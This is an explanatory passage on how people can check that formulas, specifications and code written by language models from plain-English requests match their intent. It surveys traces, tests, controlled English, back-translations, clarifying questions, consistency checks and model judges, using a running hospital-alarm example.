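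An answer covers only the input in the question. A program that drops repeated numbers and then sorts the rest also returns [1, 3, 4] in the first example. The user would need another test, such as [4, 2, 2, 1], to find out whether the program keeps the original order. TiCoder will present such a test only if some of its candidate programs sort the list and others don't. Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough candidates to expose such differences takes more and more computation as programs get longer.

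Some tasks also lack a convincing test. For example, successfully running `import numpy` doesn't prove that a computer has the Python package numpy, because the import also succeeds if the current folder contains a file called `numpy.py`. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, would rather have the user read a specification.

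### Formal languages that look like English

Their system, Astrogator, checks programs written in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers remotely. The user reads a formal query that resembles her own request. For example, "Move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt" becomes:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word `remote` shows which computer each path is on. Without it, a request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying within the remote machine, or between it and the machine that controls it. Councilman and colleagues intended a copy within the remote machine, but all six language models they tried wrote code that copied from the controlling machine to the remote one.

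Astrogator's designers also considered how a user might wrongly believe that a query matches her intention. For example, she might approve a detail she knows nothing about, such as Debian's name for the numpy package, `python3-numpy`. The query therefore uses only `numpy`, and a database that people have checked supplies the right name for each operating system. On 21 tasks, Astrogator's verifier confirmed 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the verifier compares programs with queries, not how well people spot a wrong query.

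A query also leaves out some requirements. A user who wants a copy of a code repository may not think to say that the software for copying it must already be installed. Astrogator can list what a program assumes or adds beyond the query, and Councilman and colleagues propose showing the user that list. In their evaluation, however, they accepted any program that satisfied the query.

*Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (Gordon and Matskevich, 2023) describes a way to use controlled English inside the proof assistant Lean, so that a theorem can include the sentence "addone is monotone". A dictionary gives each word a grammatical role and a formal meaning. In "four is even", "four" stands for the number 4, "even" stands for a property, and "is" means that a thing has a property. The grammar combines these meanings into the claim that 4 is even. Lean also receives a record that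 anyone can inspect, showing how the grammar interpreted each word and built the sentence's meaning.

They object to using a machine-learning model for the translation because it provides no such record and no precise way to correct how it interprets a single word. With a dictionary, an engineer can change the entry for "monotone", and the change will apply to every sentence that uses the word. An expert can also write her own version of a claim and have Lean check a proof that it agrees with the English one. Their prototype handled descriptions from a textbook on verified programs with only minor rewording, but it covers a small part of English, and somebody has to write an entry for each new word.

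Both approaches have the same problem as Attempto, where "A nurse answers every alarm" is grammatical English but has a formal meaning most nurses wouldn't expect. A reader may or may not expect `copy files with glob="*.war"` to include files in subfolders, and has to check the language's definition to be sure. The designers can reduce the risk by choosing words whose formal and everyday meanings rarely differ, and by making people write out distinctions such as `remote`. Kuhn's experiments suggest that readers do well on average with this kind of English. To find out how often they are misled, researchers would have to test them on sentences where the two meanings differ.

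### Explanations and pictures

A language model can also translate the formula back into ordinary English. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements five times each and explain every formula in a paragraph or two. They found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas.

An accurate explanation of a formula can still mislead readers. One requirement allowed an operator to override an automatic system manually except during two special conditions. Many of the wrong formulas permitted overrides when neither condition was active but did not forbid them otherwise, so a system that always allowed overrides would have satisfied these formulas. "When neither condition is active, the operator may override" describes such a formula correctly. But most readers would infer that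 the operator may not override at other times, and would approve the sentence because it seems to match the requirement.

If the same model writes the formula and the explanation, the same mistake can appear in both. A model that misreads G(*alarm* → F *call*) as requiring a separate call for each alarm will probably repeat the error in its explanation. Because the model was also given the original request, its explanation may restate the request instead of the formula. A back-translation is more useful if it comes from a different model that is given only the formula, or from a rule-based program like Attempto's paraphraser.

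Newcomb and Ochoa recommend supplementing the explanations with ltl2timeline, a program that draws a temporal-logic formula as a timeline. It works from the formula, so it can't copy a language model's misunderstanding of the request. It may help people see whether something has to happen at the next step or only eventually. But the most common fault, found in 32 of the wrong formulas, was leaving out part of the requirement. One requirement said that only the person who started a call could talk and that everyone else could only listen, and models often captured just one half. If a formula covered only talking, its timeline would show a sensible rule, and the reader would have to remember that there should also be one about listening.

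### Clarifying questions

Some mistakes are easier to prevent by asking the user what she means before writing the final formula. ClarifySTL (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks first for missing details and then for ambiguity. If it detects an ambiguity, it generates several formulas, translates them back into English, and uses the differences between the translations to write a question.

Their main example is a requirement about two signals, *x₁* and *x₂*. Between 10 and 150 seconds, if *x₁* exceeds 0.2, then *x₂* will decrease for the next 30 seconds. ClarifySTL asks how much *x₂* should decrease, and the user says 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and she says they begin the first time *x₁* exceeds 0.2. These are good questions, and the second is easy to overlook. But the final formula is:

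F[10,150](*x₁* > 0.2) → G[0,30](*x₂* < 0.5)

The user answered both questions clearly, but the formula doesn't match her answers. Under Fang and colleagues' definitions, the interval [0,30] starts at time 0. If *x₁* first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the user wants a condition on *x₂* from 100 to 130 seconds, but the formula restricts *x₂* from 0 to 30 seconds. The formula also requires *x₂* to stay below 0.5, whereas the clarified requirement said that it would decrease by 0.5.

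Fang and colleagues report that ClarifySTL detected missing details and ambiguities with an average accuracy of 90.9%, and that in a human evaluation it clarified 93.8% of defective requirements. They had GPT-4o create the detection examples by adding defects to clear requirements, such as replacing "exceeds 50" with "is high". These defects may be easier to spot than those people create by accident. ClarifySTL's formulas scored about 13% higher than the best earlier system's on the main accuracy measure, but that measure compares symbols position by position, so a formula with the wrong starting time could still score well. A second measure, which checks whether formulas give the same results on sample signals, is a better test of meaning.

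For the hospital, a system like this would probably ask how soon after an alarm the call must come. It is less likely to ask whether the nurse has to be awake, because the sentence has no vague word about that.

### Mechanical checks

A consistency checker can find some errors without any information about the user. It looks for a trace that satisfies all the rules at once, and if there isn't one, it can identify a small group of rules that conflict. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses such a checker on formulas that small language models have written. It returns the conflicting rules to the model for another attempt and also shows them to the engineer, since the original requirements may themselves be inconsistent.

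A consistency check can miss conflicts between rules. Suppose the hospital requires a call within 60 seconds of every alarm and also forbids calls between midnight and 6 a.m. A checker would find these rules consistent, because a night with no alarms satisfies both. It would find the conflict only if the hospital added a statement that an alarm sounds at 3 a.m. This is vacuous satisfaction again, and engineers can look for it by checking whether the rules still allow each situation they are supposed to cover.

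Rules can also be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could require the grant at the same step, the next step, or some later step. Each reading is consistent. They say nobody can fully evaluate whether a translation has the right meaning, because there is no authoritative answer to compare it with.

Tests can show whether a specification is too weak. A checker takes an input with its correct output, changes the output, and sees whether the specification rejects the changed version. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and didn't allow duplicates. An automated check showed that an empty result always passed, because the specification didn't require the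 result to include the common elements. The reviewers had missed this and several other errors. The quality of the check depends on which wrong outputs it tries, and somebody still has to supply the correct ones.

A related test for mathematics requires knowing that a problem has exactly one answer, but not what that answer is. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to prove the same Lean statement with different answers filled in. If Lean accepts proofs for two of them, the statement must be wrong. One example problem asks how many children there are if 12 sweets are shared out and each child gets 4. The Lean version required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 were provable, which exposed the missing condition.

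The test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements that openly available translation models wrote, and 1.8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, on 626 problems from mathematics competitions and a standard benchmark. These are minimum error rates, because the test works only when a program proves a second answer. It also misses any wrong statement that has a single answer. If the translation had given each child 3 sweets, the only provable answer would be 4, and the statement would pass. But a flag is conclusive as long as the problem really has one answer, so nobody has to trust another model's opinion.

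The same idea can work for a specification if the user knows something that any correct version must imply. For example, the hospital might know that a night with an unanswered alarm is never acceptable. A program can then check whether the specification allows such a night, even if nobody has fully defined an acceptable night.

### When models agree

Developers often have other language models judge whether a formal text is faithful, partly because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Adding a second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each judge misses 10 of 100 unfaithful translations. If their mistakes are independent, we would expect only about 1 unfaithful translation to get past both, but if they miss the same ones, all 10 will, just as with one judge.

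Models' mistakes can coincide strongly, as they did on the override requirement. Only about 5 of the 30 attempts at it were correct, and four of the six models never got it right. The models came from four companies, so using a judge model from a different company doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent. Newer models have since replaced these six, but they may share other mistakes. Agreement between one model's repeated answers is also weak evidence that they are correct. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model in that study on a first attempt but the least consistent, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

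Agreement is more convincing when the models have different information or do different jobs. One model could translate the request into a formula, a second could turn that formula back into English without seeing the request, and a third could translate that English into a new formula. If a program then proves that the first and last formulas are equivalent, the English version probably preserved the first formula's meaning. But the first model may have misunderstood the request, in which case the other two will preserve the mistake.

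Even perfect and independent judges could only determine what the request would normally mean. Nearly every model and most people would probably read "After every alarm, a nurse must be called" as allowing any nurse. Their agreement is good evidence of English usage, but it would do little to reveal that a hospital had meant its charge nurse.

Disagreement among candidates is often more useful than agreement, because it shows where to ask the user a question. ARTEMIS, TiCoder and ClarifySTL all depend on such disagreement. If every candidate contains the same mistake, the system has nothing to ask about, and the user may take the lack of questions as a sign that nothing is wrong.

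### What a person still has to read

Each method spares the user some formulas and asks her to trust something else instead.

| Method | What the user judges | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing traces | short sequences of events | that one candidate is right |
| Tests | outputs for particular inputs | that the program does as she wants on other inputs |
| Readable formal language | the whole specification | that its words mean what she thinks |
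| Explanation or timeline | a paragraph or picture | that it reflects the formula and she notices what is missing |
| Clarifying questions | the wording of her own request | that the formula matches her answers |
| Mechanical checks | any warnings | that the specification has no other kind of error |
| Model judges | perhaps the cases where they disagree | that they don't share a mistake |

The user could also check the things in the last column, but each check would rely on something else that needs checking. To make sure an explanation matches its formula, she could ask for a second explanation, but then she would have to trust that one. To check the definition of *alarm* in a dictionary, she would have to read other words that also need definitions.

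Some of the things the manager has to trust are much easier to check than others, so the methods are not equivalent despite the regress. If the hospital has 200 rules and each needs three distinguishing traces, somebody has to judge 600 nights. If all the rules use the same 50 words, an expert could examine those 50 definitions once, and she could then read the rules in controlled English. She would still need a few traces for sentences whose formal meaning might surprise her.

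The most natural point to stop checking is when the user can look at a specific outcome and recognise it as right or wrong. To do this, she needs a description that includes what matters to her. ARTEMIS is designed to keep its traces simple, with about three variables each on average, which makes them easier to judge. But a trace that shows only "alarm, then call to Ben" looks fine even if Ben is off duty and asleep at home. If the software also had the duty roster, it could add to the trace that Ben is off duty, even though no candidate formula mentions it, and the manager would object at once.
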